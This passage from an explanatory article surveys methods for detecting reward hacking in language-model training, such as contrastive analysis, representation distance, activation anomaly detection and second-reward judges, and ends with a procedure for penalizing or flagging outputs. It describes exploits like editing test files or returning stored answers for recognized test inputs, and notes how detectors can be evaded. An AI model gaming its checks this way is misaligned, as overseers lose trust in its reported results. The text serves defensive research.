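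Another option is to compare an output with other attempts at the same task. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with 517 synthetic records of programming sessions, 249 of which contained no reward hacks. Language models had to find the hacks, looking at records one at a time or in groups of up to ten. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single records and 63% on groups, on a measure that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. Newer models may do better.

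Grouping could reveal the exploit if the other attempts left the tests alone, but it would not by itself show that the novel patch was good. Deshpande and colleagues found that detection improved when a group contained more honest records. Models were also much worse at detecting hacks that depended on the meaning of the task than hacks visible in the form of the code.

Developers can also change the feature map. If the only feature is whether a patch edits the test file, the exploit is separated from the other three patches and the novel patch looks ordinary. This fails when an exploit doesn't edit the test file, such as a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers.

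Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, let a reward model learn the features. They trained it to represent each response as a list of numbers, keeping what helps predict human preferences and discarding the rest. They then measured how far a response lies from those the model gave before reinforcement learning:

distance = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

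Here s is the response's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier responses. The covariance gives more weight to departures in directions where the earlier responses varied little. Across four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked responses were much farther from the mean than normal ones. Subtracting this distance from the reward gave better results than a KL penalty. With a Llama 2 model and prompts that tested helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the new method's responses 57% of the time and the KL version's 13%, and the rest were ties.

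GPT-4 also decided which responses were hacks, so these results show mainly that the distance matches GPT-4's judgments. The comparison included hacked and normal responses but no separate group of unusually good ones, so it doesn't show where the equivalent of the novel patch would fall. The method also doesn't work with every reward model. *InfoRM* (2024), an earlier version of the work, notes that outliers in other reward models' representations correspond only weakly to hacking. Features that predict approval also can't reveal an exploit that raters approve of.

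A detector can also use a model's internal activity as its features. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests this on models trained to answer wrongly in certain contexts. On an addition task, several detectors had a perfect AUROC at their best layer. But one of them averaged 0.87 across layers, and developers without labeled anomalies wouldn't know which layer to use. This approach might separate the exploit from the novel patch if cheating produces a distinct pattern of activity, but an unfamiliar honest method could also produce unfamiliar activity.

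### A second reward with different errors

An exploit usually depends on a particular flaw in a reward, so a second reward without that flaw should score it lower. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a controlled version of this situation. One language model judge scored responses against written criteria. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 when it found a chosen feature in the response, such as praise of the response itself, and the policy trained on the total.

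The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The total reward kept rising while the first judge's score leveled off or fell, and the growing gap between the two showed roughly when hacking began, between steps 68 and 478. On a health benchmark, a model trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, while one trained without a bonus scored 47.4.

Reward hacking started sooner when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good responses early in training. The policy could then learn the shortcut while learning to do the task well. Such shortcuts are hard to distinguish from good behavior at first because the two occur together.

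Wang and colleagues also tested detectors that had access to only the total reward. Two monitors that judged each step's reasoning separately missed the hacking in three of six runs. An agent that compared early and late responses found it in all six, though its timing was off by an average of 20 steps. Comparing a policy's responses over time can therefore reveal a shortcut that looks harmless in any one response, but learning a good new method would also change the responses.

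For the patches, a second reward from a judge that reads the code could give the exploit a low score without penalizing either correct patch. This fails when the two rewards share a flaw. If each misses 10% of exploits and their errors are unrelated, 1% get past both, but if they miss the same exploits, 10% do. Wang and colleagues used the same language model for both judges, so their first judge lacked the added flaw but could still have had others. Requiring both rewards to be high can also exclude the novel patch if either judge gives unfamiliar methods low scores.

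### Deciding whether to penalize, flag or accept

The right response to a flag depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a flagged output is an exploit, H the harm from accepting an exploit, V the value lost by rejecting an honest output, and c the cost of an inspection. The expected costs are

accept: p × H
reject: (1 − p) × V
inspect: c, if the reviewer is always right

In the earlier example, p is 0.16. If H is 10, V is 1 and c is 0.1, the expected loss is 1.6 from accepting, 0.84 from rejecting and 0.1 from inspecting, so inspecting is best. If H is 1,000 and the reviewer misses one exploit in ten, the expected loss from inspecting rises to about 16 and rejecting is best, even though most of the rejected outputs are honest.

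Developers can block a dangerous action on suspicion but save training penalties for confirmed exploits. Penalizing every output that a detector flags would push the policy toward exploits the detector misses, and Pan and colleagues warn that a detector used in training would have to withstand this pressure.

A reasonable procedure would be as follows:

1. Check the result in a way the policy can't influence. If it fails, withhold the reward for success, however familiar the output looks. VARL does this by multiplying its two scores. If it passes a check that covers the whole task, as a proof checker does for a formal theorem, accept it however unusual it is.
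2. If the check is incomplete, look for specific forbidden acts, such as edits to the test files. Penalize those that the evidence confirms.
3. If the output is still unusual for no clear reason, flag it without changing its reward. Give the reviewer the finished work, a record of how it earned its score and an ordinary output for the same task.
4. If nobody can inspect it in time, accept it when a mistake would be small and reversible, and block it when a mistake could be serious.
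5. Add good departures to the reference data so that similar ones no longer trigger the alarm. Turn confirmed exploits into direct checks or corrections to the reward.
6. Inspect a random sample of the outputs that raised no alarm, because some exploits will look ordinary.
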